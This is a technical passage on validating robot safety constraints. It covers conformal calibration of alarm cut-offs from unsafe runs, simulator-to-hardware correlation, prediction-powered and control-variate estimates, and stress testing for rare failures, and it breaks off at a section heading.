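A safety critic gives a score rather than a margin in centimetres, so a team can't subtract the gap between simulation and hardware from it. The team has to know whether the score crosses the cut-off before the robot breaks the constraint. The *SAC-Loco* cut-off of 0.9, for example, may work for simulated falls but be too low on a real robot.

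A run is unsafe if it would contain a violation without intervention. The missed-alarm rate is the share of unsafe runs in which the alarm doesn't fire in time, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs in which it fires. An alarm that is always on has a missed-alarm rate of zero, but it is useless because it also fires in every safe run.

Only unsafe runs provide evidence about missed alarms. A team with 299 clean runs can bound the violation probability at 1%, but it learns nothing about the missed-alarm rate because those runs contain no violations to detect. If the robot violates its constraint in 1% of runs, collecting 30 unsafe runs takes about 3,000 runs. Safer robots require even more runs, so in practice teams have to provoke failures or find substitutes for them.

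### Ranking the unsafe runs

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, set the cut-off from a small number of unsafe examples. For a robot, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Run the robot with the alarm disconnected and keep the M unsafe runs.
2. Give each one the lowest score that the critic produced while there was still time to prevent the violation.
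3. Sort these scores and use the k-th smallest as the cut-off. The alarm fires whenever the score is at or below it.

If the next run is unsafe and exchangeable with the M earlier unsafe runs, the alarm misses it with probability (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1), ignoring ties. The team keeps this probability at or below ε by using the conformal quantile, k = ⌈(1 − ε)(M + 1)⌉, calculated from unsafe runs alone. Here ε limits the missed-alarm rate, not the violation probability.

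In a hypothetical set of 30 unsafe quadruped runs, 27 have scores of 0.80 or lower, and the other three have 0.84, 0.88 and 0.93. For ε = 5%, k is 30, so the cut-off is the highest score, 0.93, and the missed-alarm rate averages 1/31, or 3.2%. A cut-off of 0.88 would raise the average to 2/31, or 6.5%, which is above the 5% limit. The original cut-off of 0.9 would have missed one of the 30 runs. The team chose it before seeing those runs, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies and gives an upper limit of 15% on its missed-alarm rate.

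With fewer than 19 unsafe runs, k is larger than M and the alarm has to stay on all the time. Randomizing when the alarm fires can reduce false alarms, but not by much. Luo and colleagues prove that any rule based only on the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (M + 1)ε, which is 50% with nine unsafe runs and a 5% limit. They recommend about 1.5/ε − 1 unsafe examples, or 29 for a 5% limit.

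The 3.2% is again an average over possible calibration sets. If the runs are independent, this particular cut-off has a 21% chance (0.95^30) of missing more than 5% of unsafe runs. Luo and colleagues argue that a guarantee with a separate confidence level needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, or about 600 here by their formula, but the formula relies on an inequality that is loose when misses are rare. If the team sets the cut-off at the highest score, 59 unsafe runs are enough for 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5%, though it will tend to cause more false alarms than a cut-off based on 30 runs.

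### Low miss rates and uneven false alarms

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded driving and synthetic grasps, without a physical robot. In the driving tests, an existing model predicted where other road users would go, and the score was the predicted distance to them, weighted so that those straight ahead counted as closer. One dataset, nuScenes, has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Taking one trajectory per scene to avoid correlated samples left 50 to 70 unsafe examples for setting the cut-off. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average missed-alarm rate came within one or two percentage points of the target.

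The false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%. Even a 1% rate would mean nearly two false alarms an hour for a system that made one judgment every 20 seconds.

The missed-alarm rate varied more between splits than Luo and colleagues suggest. On a second driving dataset, with a target of 6%, its standard deviation was 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. They report this as a variance of 0.0014 and call it very low. Some of the spread probably comes from small test sets. The rest is what a team should expect when a few dozen examples determine the cut-off.

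In the grasping test, a neural network estimated the probability that a gripper would pick up an object, and a failed grasp counted as unsafe. The false-alarm rate was 11% when missed alarms were limited to 5%, and 4% when the limit was 10%. When the researchers replaced the network's estimate with random numbers, the missed-alarm rate stayed within the limit, but the false-alarm rate was 90–95%. A bad critic therefore leaves the guarantee intact but makes the alarm useless. The test provides little evidence about small samples, however, because the 2022 conference version describes about 500,000 grasps, half of which were available for setting the cut-off.

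### Unsafe runs without the damage

A team can collect unsafe runs by catching the robot with a tether when it falls, replacing hard obstacles with foam, or asking a person to mark where a run became unsafe. Each method can shift the cut-off. The alarm fires too often if the cut-off is too high and misses violations if it is too low.

| Source of unsafe runs | Possible problem | Cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
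| Arrested falls | The line catches a robot that would have recovered | Too high |
| Arrested falls | Hard shoves produce lower scores than slow slips do | Too low |
| Soft obstacles | Nobody notices the lightest contacts | Too low |
| Soft obstacles | The robot's camera sees bright foam more easily than a grey table leg | Too low |
| Human labels | A cautious person stops the run early | Too high |
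| Human labels | A lenient person stops it late or not at all | Too low |

Arrested falls are censored outcomes, and counting them all as unsafe is again the cautious choice, but it can cause many false alarms. With 30 unsafe runs and a 5% limit, the highest score among those runs sets the cut-off, so a single recoverable stumble with a score of 0.99 would make the alarm fire almost constantly. Foam is riskier because a light brush against it may leave no trace, and the runs with these contacts are probably the unsafe runs with the highest scores. A contact sensor on the foam would detect many of them.

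Provoking failures doesn't by itself break the guarantee. Luo and colleagues point out that the cut-off depends only on the unsafe examples, so their share of the data doesn't matter. However, it does matter which kinds of failure the data include. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, set an alarm for a simulated four-rotor drone using crashes from only one half of a room. The missed-alarm rate rose well above its 5% target as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the recorded crashes came from that half, the rate stayed close to 5%.

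### A person with a stop button

In the same study, a person watches a policy's flights and stops any that look unsafe. The last state of each stopped flight becomes an unsafe example. A new state's score is its squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus its squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger. Feldman and colleagues set the cut-off by scoring each unsafe example against the others and taking the conformal quantile of those scores. They prove that this method needs no separate calibration set, which helps when there are only 25 unsafe examples.

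In one simulation, a quadcopter flew toward a goal without knowing about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 crashes and a 20% limit on missed alarms, the alarm stopped every dangerous flight in a test of 50. In a second simulation, a drone used a camera to steer through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 videos and stopped 45 of them. The missed-alarm rate, averaged over 20 random splits, was within the limit.

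These limits concern what the labeller would have flagged. Someone watching a video can't see a motor overheating, so a low missed-alarm rate doesn't show that the alarm catches overheating. Two labellers may also disagree, so Feldman and colleagues suggest setting an alarm from each person's labels and checking how well it covers the other's. If coverage is poor, the robot can use both alarms and respond to either.

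For the hardware test, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights in a photorealistic model of the laboratory and flagged 52, for example because the drone passed under a table or through a ladder. The team then added a backup that steers toward earlier safe flights when the planned path enters the flagged region. The real quadcopter made 30 flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. It flew higher over the table and didn't fly through the ladder, but it sometimes entered states that the alarm would flag, which didn't happen in simulation. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the sim-to-real gap may explain this. The paper gives no violation count for these flights, and even 30 flights without a violation would only put an upper bound of 9.5% on the violation probability.

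### Firing early enough

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. Under the guarantee in the quadcopter study, an alarm counts as successful even if it fires at the moment the person would press stop, so any lead time has to come from cautious labelling.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) counts a late alarm as a miss. A simulated pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second, in an aircraft whose exact dynamics are unknown. A run is unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alarm must fire at least 0.25 seconds before that. A linear model uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, and the alarm scores that prediction.

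They set the cut-off from 50 unsafe simulated runs, repeated this with 10 datasets and tested each alarm on 500 runs. The average missed-alarm rate stayed below the limit, and the method produced fewer false alarms than versions without the prediction step. An alarm based directly on predicted sideways acceleration did at least as well, so a team that knows the exact acceleration limit may not need a learned score. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal, so a real pilot would need more warning than that, though an automatic backup could act sooner.

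### Fifty real spills

Both Feldman studies set their cut-offs from simulated runs. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that conformal methods assume the same conditions in deployment as in the data, which is false when the data come from a simulator. This is a good reason to set the cut-off from hardware runs. The critic can still learn in simulation, because only the runs that set the cut-off have to resemble those in deployment.

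In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used hardware data to set the alarm threshold for a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle of rice, which is harmless if spilled. A world model, a learned simulator that predicts the robot's next sensor readings, estimates the probability that the next 16 actions will cause a spill. The arm stops if the estimate reaches the threshold.

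The team let the arm spill the rice 50 times and recorded the model's highest estimate for the actions that caused each spill. Higher estimates mean more danger, so the cut-off is found by counting up from the lowest. For a 12% limit on missed alarms, it is the sixth-lowest of the 50 estimates, which gives an average missed-alarm rate of 6/51, or 11.8%. The cut-off was 0.24 for a model with a camera and a touch sensor, but only 0.02 for a model with a camera alone, whose estimates were often near zero just before a spill.

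| Result over 50 runs each | Camera only | Camera and touch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full bottle: spilled (missed alarm) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: stopped (false alarm) | 82% | 40% |

Both missed-alarm rates are close to the 12% limit, although 7 spills in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 27%. Calibration made the two models about equally safe, but the camera-only model raised twice as many false alarms because its predictions were poor. Raising its cut-off would have reduced false alarms but let more spills through. The better sensor reduced them while keeping the missed-alarm rate about the same.

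### After the alarm, the data change

The main objection to these guarantees is that they apply to a robot that does not act on its alarms. Once an alarm triggers a backup action, the robot enters states that the original policy never reached, and the calibration runs provide no information about the scores there. The backup action can also cause a violation itself. Luo and colleagues leave the effect of the alarm on later outcomes to future work.

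The bound on violations without warning still holds with a backup controller if the original policy runs unchanged until the first alarm. Feldman and colleagues designed their backup this way and compared it with two controllers that avoid the flagged region from the start. In 50 simulated flights each, the crash rate fell from 52% to 14% with the backup, but only to 32% and 30% with the other two controllers. Crashes with those two moved to the corners of the obstacles, just outside the flagged region.

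The rest of the risk comes from the backup. Let p be the violation probability without an alarm, a the probability that the alarm fires in a run, and b the share of those runs in which the robot still breaks the constraint. Then

P(violation) ≤ εp + ab.

In the quadcopter simulation, ε was 10% and p was 52%, so the first term was about 5%. Feldman and colleagues use that term as a rule of thumb for the whole crash rate, assuming the backup rarely fails. They found it roughly accurate across a larger set of simulations, but the 14% crash rate in this comparison is almost three times the estimate.

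Kim and colleagues avoid the second term by ending each run when the alarm fires. This is reasonable for an arm handling a bottle, since the arm spills nothing more once it stops, but not for a walking robot, which falls over if it freezes mid-stride.

Otherwise the team has to measure b, the rate at which the backup fails after an alarm, which is slow. Suppose p is 4%, ε is 5%, the alarm fires in 10% of runs, and the team wants to show that b is at most 5%. The limit on the overall violation rate is then 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7%. Showing that b is at most 5% takes 59 runs in which the alarm fires and the backup works, or about 590 runs in all. The team could instead test the policy, alarm and backup together as one frozen policy and count violations. This takes 427 runs without a violation for the same 0.7% limit, and it needs no assumption about what happens after the alarm. The unsafe runs are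 therefore best used to choose the cut-off, and a count of violations in new runs should decide whether the robot passes.

Liu and colleagues test a whole system in this way, though they count successes rather than violations. Their robot arm fits a wrench onto a nut, and when a network trained in simulation predicts failure, the arm lifts the wrench and tries again. In 50 real trials for each of three sizes, retrying raised the success rate from 94% to 100%, from 92% to 100% and from 92% to 96%. They chose the cut-off for predicting failure without any guarantee, but the trial results don't depend on one. With retries, two of the sizes had no failures, which bounds the failure probability at 5.8% for each.

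Another reply is to calculate how much the guarantee could weaken. If the unsafe states after the change differ from the old ones by a total variation distance d (the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event), Feldman and colleagues show that the missed-alarm rate rises by at most

(N/(N + 1))(2d − d²),

where N is the number of unsafe examples. With N = 25 and d = 0.1, a 5% limit becomes 23%. The team would also have to know d, which it can't estimate well from a few violations.

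Recalibrating the alarm by adding data from normal operation to the old examples biases the cut-off upward. When the alarm is on, the violations it prevents never enter the data, and the only violations without a prior warning are those it missed, whose scores all lie above the cut-off. To avoid this bias, the team can choose some tethered runs at random, log the alarm in them without connecting it to the backup, and use only those runs to update the cut-off.

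## Using simulated runs to save hardware trials

Teams can count violations using hardware runs alone, but 299 clean runs take about 50 hours of robot time. A simulator can produce that many in minutes, so teams want simulated runs to replace some of the hardware runs. They usually begin by checking whether the simulated score rises and falls with the real one.

### Measuring agreement between simulator and robot

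The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For simulated scores s and real scores r with standard deviations σ_s and σ_r, it is

ρ = Cov(s, r) / (σ_s σ_r).

Pearson's correlation equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they show no linear trend. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the simulator and the robot produce the same order.

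In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) used the Pearson correlation to compare whole policies and named the result the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. Each data point pairs one policy's average score in simulation with its average score on the robot. They scanned a laboratory room in 3D and ran nine navigation policies both in the scanned copy and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours.

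For success rates, the coefficient was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. Much of the problem was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, but the real robot stopped on contact, so policies that had learned to use sliding as a shortcut could not do so on hardware.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of wall sliding and motor noise and kept the one with the highest correlation. With sliding and noise both off, the coefficient rose to 0.844. They chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same nine policies, which biases the result upward. With only nine points, the usual approximation gives a wide 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.97.

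Matching the simulation to the real setup made a similar difference in *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023). The coefficient was −0.475 when the simulated scores came from a general benchmark and 0.895 when they came from simulations of the real robots' tasks.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot arms, along with another measure of agreement. They objected that the Pearson correlation penalizes a simulator that gets the order right but not the straight line, and that it can swing wildly when the policies perform about equally well. Rank correlation ignores how much a wrong order matters. Their mean maximum rank violation looks at each policy i, finds the policies j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it,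 and takes the largest difference in real score:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| × [1 if the simulator reverses i and j, otherwise 0].

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 40% of real runs. A simulator that swaps the first two in its ranking has an MMRV of (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. One that swaps the last two has an MMRV of about 0.27. The rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the second mistake is much worse.

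For six policies on three kinds of task, SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 and an average Pearson correlation of 0.924. Ranking the policies by their prediction error on recorded demonstrations, a common shortcut, gave an average MMRV of 0.375 and an average correlation of 0.308.

Recent studies report similar figures. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results with 752 real trials of picking up objects and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. Its correlations for opening and closing objects were positive but less certain, because it had fewer real trials of those tasks. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports both Pearson correlation and MMRV.

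Some teams now replace the physics simulator with a world model that generates camera video. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's video model Veo in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. Video models make new scenes quick to set up, but they can hallucinate and still don't reliably reproduce real dynamics. Generated video also contains no contact-force data, so a team can't read a force limit from it directly.

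All the correlations above concern task performance, which is a poor substitute for a safety constraint. A gripper that misses a cup fails at its task without harming anything. In the experiment by Kadian and colleagues, a run ended early only after more than 40 collisions, so a robot could hit obstacles dozens of times and still succeed. A team with a collision limit would have to compare simulated collisions with real ones.

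### Why high correlation does not validate a constraint

Even a correlation between the right safety margins can be misleading. Here are five invented runs of a quadruped, with the real safety margin in centimetres and three simulators' predictions of it.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Pearson | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real robot | 16 | 11 | 6 | 1 | −4 | | |
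| Simulator 5 cm too optimistic | 21 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulator accurate only in easy runs | 16 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Simulator with only the order right | 30 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The robot violated its constraint in one of five runs, but all three simulators predicted no violations. A constant offset in a simulator's predictions does not change their correlation with the hardware results. The second simulator's predictions were accurate for the other four runs, which makes its error on the violating run easy to miss.

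The same thing happens in real data. Li and colleagues varied how closely the simulated scene matched the real one while three policies opened and closed drawers. Five of the variants had the same MMRV, 0.087, but the average difference between simulated and real success rates ranged from 20 to 33 percentage points. In another test, the Octo-Base policy had a success rate of 0% with the simulator's original arm colors and 29% after the team adjusted them. Li and colleagues state that they aim to get the policies' relative performance right, not to reproduce each policy's real behavior.

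Kadian and colleagues' tuned simulator had a correlation of 0.875 with real results on a second score, which combines success with path length on a scale from 0 to 1. It still underestimated one policy's score by 0.16. That error was in the cautious direction, but the correlation would be just as high if every error were reversed.

The correlation also depends on which policies are compared. A high correlation is easy to get when the group includes both excellent and very poor policies, and SIMPLER's six included one from the start of its training. Policies that reach a final safety test, by contrast, all have low violation rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation can be unstable among policies with similar real success rates.

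A high correlation between simulated and real results across policies helps a team decide which policy to send to hardware. The number of hardware runs the team can save on that policy depends on a different correlation, between matched real and simulated runs of the same policy.

### Correcting the simulated average

Let Y be the score of a real run and f the score of its matched simulated run. The score can be a safety margin, or 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean run. The average real score is then

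E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f].

A team can estimate the first term from N simulated runs, which are cheap, and the second from n paired runs:

estimate = (average of f over N simulated runs) + (average of Y − f over n pairs).

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed to combine a few careful measurements with many machine predictions. For example, astronomers can correct a computer's classification of a large set of galaxies with a small set that people have labelled.

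Suppose a simulated robot violates a safety constraint in 3% of 10,000 runs. In 100 paired runs, the real robot has 6 violations and the simulated one has 4. Adding the difference of 2 percentage points to the simulated rate of 3% gives an estimate of 5% for the real robot. The hardware runs alone would give 6%. The combined estimate is lower because the paired runs seem to have included a larger share of hard conditions than the full set of simulated runs, since the simulated robot had violations in 4% of the pairs but only 3% overall.

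The estimate is correct on average, however inaccurate the simulator is, as long as the pairs and the extra simulated runs draw their conditions from the same distribution. If the simulator always overestimates the margin by 5 cm, every pair shows the same difference, so the error can be corrected exactly when estimating the average margin.

How much this helps depends on the variance. If the extra simulated runs are separate from the pairs, the variance of the estimate is

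Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n,

compared with Var(Y)/n for hardware alone. More simulation shrinks only the first term. The method therefore pays off only if the differences vary less than the real scores do. If Y and f have equal variance, then Var(Y − f) = 2(1 − ρ)Var(Y), and the correlation must be above 0.5.

### Giving the simulator less weight

With a weak correlation, a team can multiply the simulated scores by a weight β before using them. Statisticians call this the method of control variates. The variance of the difference becomes

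Var(Y − βf) = Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, f) + β² Var(f).

The variance of Y − βf is smallest at β = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), where it equals (1 − ρ²)Var(Y). A simulator whose output is uncorrelated with the hardware results gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't increase the variance. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) points out that any weight between zero and twice the best value reduces the variance, so the weight doesn't have to be exact.

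The table shows how many paired runs give the same precision as 100 hardware runs alone, assuming unlimited simulation and equal variance in both sets of scores.

| Correlation between matched runs | Pairs needed, β = 1 | Pairs needed, best β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, work out the variance when simulation is limited. With n pairs and k extra simulated runs, the best weight gives

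(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n)).

At a correlation of 0.7, 1,000 extra simulated runs reduce the number of hardware runs needed from 100 to 54, each paired with a simulated run. This is close to the limit of 51. With only 100 extra simulated runs, 72 pairs are needed.

*Sim2Val* also suggests raising the correlation by training a function to predict the real score from the simulated score and the conditions of the run. Any pairs used for training can't count toward the estimate. The paper's condition for when this reduces the variance compares only the correlation terms and doesn't account for having fewer pairs. If a team uses half its pairs for training and starts from a correlation of 0.5, the function has to raise the correlation above 0.79 to reduce the variance. Training on old data from a similar robot leaves all the pairs available for the estimate.

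### SureSim: 60 paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested prediction-powered inference on a real robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, gives a confidence interval for the average score that is valid for any number of trials if the score has known upper and lower limits.

The team collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A Franka Panda arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box. The team scored each real run from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with partial credit in between. To reduce variation in the simulated score, they averaged it over 20 slightly different starting positions for each real starting position.

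They drew 60 paired trials at random from their data, computed a 90% confidence interval, and repeated this 100 times. For comparison, they counted how many hardware trials would give an equally narrow interval without simulation.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Hardware trials saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion policy, 5 positions | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
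| π₀, 4 positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, 3 positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The diffusion policy had learned to pick up only a tomato, and its average score on the other objects was 0.25. Each of its 60 "trials" combined five runs with one object, so the test took 300 real runs. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the interval's average width from 0.187 to 0.16. That is still about 8 percentage points either way, far too wide for a 1% limit.

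Based on the variances alone, unlimited simulation could save 48% of trials for the diffusion policy and 35% for π₀, a general-purpose policy that the team fine-tuned on seven objects. The actual savings are smaller because an interval that is valid for small samples must also allow for extreme values that haven't appeared yet. This allowance is larger for the difference between two scores than for a single score, because the difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score.

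Badithela and colleagues also tried a two-stage version, which computes separate intervals for the simulated average and the paired difference and adds them. It needed many more simulated runs to become competitive. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the two-stage version for its mix of real and simulated robot tests.

The third row of the table is the most relevant to safety. It differs from the second row only in omitting the hardest starting position. The simulator had correctly predicted that this position would be hard, which seems to have produced most of the correlation. At the three easier positions, π₀ had an average real score of 0.983. Its occasional failures were unrelated to the simulated ones, and adding the simulator's errors doubled the variance. A correlation measured on a mixture of easy and hard conditions may therefore disappear when the mixture changes.

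A robot that is ready for a 1% test will usually have results much closer to the third row than the first. Suppose the real and simulated robots each have violations in 1% of runs, and half of the real violations also occur in the paired simulated runs. Even with a simulator this good, the correlation is only about 0.5. The best weight then saves about a quarter of the hardware runs, and β = 1 saves none. The team would also struggle to estimate the best weight, since 100 pairs contain only one real violation on average.

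The extra simulated objects in the π₀ experiment came from a public library of 3D models, and the method assumes that they represent the same population as the 120 real objects. The average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. If the library objects are harder, the estimate is about 5 percentage points too low, and more paired trials with the toy kitchen items wouldn't reveal the error. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and call for large collections of real objects with matching 3D models.

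### An objection to control variates

Control variates look better than prediction-powered inference in the table of correlations, but Badithela and colleagues object to the confidence intervals in *Sim2Val*. Those intervals use Chebyshev's inequality, which requires the true variance of the estimate or an upper bound on it. *Sim2Val* instead uses a variance estimated from the same small set of pairs, which can be too low, so the stated confidence is not guaranteed.

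To see whether this matters in practice, they generated artificial data with a known average, using 100 pairs and up to 10,000 extra simulated scores. In some settings, the control-variate intervals contained the true average less often than their stated confidence level, and adding simulated data made this worse. These failures occurred at the lower confidence levels, where the intervals were narrower than SureSim's. At 99% confidence, the control-variate intervals were still narrower and were valid, but a team with real data can't tell whether its own intervals are valid.

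This failure is surprising because Chebyshev intervals are normally very wide. At 90% confidence, they extend 3.2 standard errors to each side, about twice as far as a normal approximation. The estimated standard errors must sometimes have been much too small. At higher confidence levels, the width itself becomes a problem, because the intervals extend 10 standard errors to each side at 99% and 100 at 99.99%.

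The objection is to the interval, so a team can still weight the simulator. It can choose β from earlier data, fix it before the test, and compute a SureSim-style interval with the weighted scores. A poor choice of β widens that interval but doesn't invalidate it.

### What clean runs can never show

All these methods estimate an average. *Sim2Val* says in a footnote that rare extremes and known failure modes need attention separate from its kind of validation. There is a strict limit on what simulation can add for rare violations.

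Suppose a team sees no violations in n hardware runs or in N simulated runs. It has a rule that reports an upper bound u on the violation probability whenever every run is clean, and the rule is supposed to be right with confidence 1 − δ for any robot and any simulator. Then u cannot be below 1 − δ^(1/n), however large N is. The proof is short:

1. Assume that u is below 1 − δ^(1/n), and pick a number p between the two.
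2. Imagine a simulator that never produces a violation and a robot that has one with probability p in each run, independently of everything else.
3. The simulated runs are all clean. The hardware runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which is greater than δ because p is less than 1 − δ^(1/n).
4. Whenever that happens, the rule reports u, which is less than p and therefore false. The rule is wrong with a probability greater than δ, which contradicts its guarantee.

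After 60 clean hardware runs, the upper bound on the violation probability is 4.9% at 95% confidence, the same as the zero-violation rule gives without a simulator. Adding a million clean simulated runs does not lower it.

The limit is consistent with the savings in SureSim, where the paired runs contained many failures and partial successes and so showed how well the simulator predicted those outcomes. Pairs in which nothing goes wrong can't show whether the simulator would have predicted a violation.

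An engineer might reasonably reply that nobody uses a simulator with no connection to the robot. But then the claim rests on an assumption about that connection, and the team should state it and test it. For instance, suppose the simulator reproduces at least a share c of real violations in the matched simulated runs. Then

P(real violation) ≤ P(simulated violation) / c.

If 0.1% of simulated runs contain a violation and c is at least 50%, the real violation probability is at most 0.2%. Showing this with hardware runs alone would take about 1,500 runs without a violation.

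The hard part is showing that c is at least 50%. Doing so with 95% confidence takes at least five real violations, all of which the simulator must reproduce. A robot that breaks its constraint in 0.2% of runs would need about 2,500 runs to produce five. The team could provoke failures or use those of an older policy, but would then be assuming that the simulator reproduces the new policy's natural failures equally well. This argument may be convincing, particularly if the failures have a simple physical cause, but it is not purely statistical.

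### Simulator error that testing cannot remove

A team can also use hardware runs to improve the simulator. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies when this can work. Its examples are HIV-testing vans and vending machines, but the mathematics applies to any simulator fitted to past data.

The simulator's error can be divided into two main parts. One comes from the way people collected the data. Suppose operators let a robot walk fast only on floors that looked grippy. A simulator fitted to their logs will make fast walking look safer than it is. More logs from the same operators won't correct this error, but choosing the speed at random on every floor will.

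The other part of the simulator's error comes from its form. If it models the foot as a rigid block and the real foot is soft rubber, no friction setting will make it right everywhere. Parikh and colleagues say that further interaction with the real world cannot reduce this part. Their bound on the resulting error in a policy's predicted value grows in proportion to the planning horizon for errors in the score, and with the square of the horizon for errors in how the robot moves. A simulator that is accurate enough for a ten-second walk may therefore be too inaccurate for a ten-minute one.

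The simulator's error is "irreducible" only while the simulator's form stays fixed. Engineers can reduce it by writing a better foot model. A paired correction can remove the simulator's bias from an average, but it leaves the simulator unchanged, so the same error can recur with the next policy.

Parikh and colleagues also prove that no analysis of test results can distinguish two possible worlds that differ only in situations the tests never reach, a result similar to the argument about clean runs. Updating the simulator with more data from normal operation doesn't help, since a policy that avoids a situation never produces evidence about it. They propose using the simulator to choose experiments rather than to choose a policy. Their method directs real trials to the situations where a small error in the simulator would most change the predicted value of the policy, including situations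 the policy would never reach in normal operation.

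## Searching for rare violations instead of waiting for them

A team can also steer simulated runs toward conditions where a violation is likely. Random runs become wasteful once a policy rarely fails. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a simulated Unitree Go2 that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, random testing takes about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce a hundred.

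An engineer who wants to repair the policy needs examples of failures, and it doesn't matter how the search found them. To support a safety claim, the engineer also has to estimate the probability of a violation, which requires recording how likely each run would have been in normal operation.

### Searching for the lowest margin

Falsification treats testing as an optimization problem. The team lists the conditions it can vary, such as the timing and direction of a push, and sets a realistic range for each. It simulates a run, computes the safety margin, and lets an optimizer choose new conditions that should lower it. The search ends when a margin turns negative or the budget runs out. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, presents this as a lighter alternative to exhaustive proof for systems too large or complex to verify that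 way. The Bayesian optimization that measured the quadruped's sim-to-real gap was a similar search, with the gap in place of the margin.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an adversarial policy to topple a simulated ANYmal quadruped with pushes of up to 100 N along each axis. None of four standard push tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the adversary toppled the robot every time. The team also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the robot with a joystick, and three succeeded.

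These results are compatible. A thousand trials without a violation bound the violation probability at 0.3% under random pushes, which may almost never produce the sequence that the adversary found. The fall proves that a weakness exists, but not that the robot will encounter it in use. Falsification also tends to converge on a single failure (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). Shi and colleagues had to change the adversary's reward to find others, such as an overloaded knee motor.

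### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable run that ends in a violation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. At each time step, a reinforcement-learning program chooses a disturbance, and the simulator returns the disturbance's probability and whether a violation has occurred. The program earns more reward for likely disturbances and for reaching a violation. For example, a robot might fall after one huge shove, which has a probability of 1 in a million, or after two independent slips, which each have a probability of 1 in 100. The search should prefer the slips because their joint probability is 1 in 10,000.

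Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a search program rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may learn to choose only ordinary ones and never find a failure. Engineers often add a hint, such as a reward for bringing a car closer to a pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer found failures without that hint by using Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for hard exploration problems.

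Finding a violation doesn't tell us the overall probability of violations. If a robot can fail in a thousand different ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million, each one accounts for only a thousandth of the total risk.

### Importance sampling, with numbers

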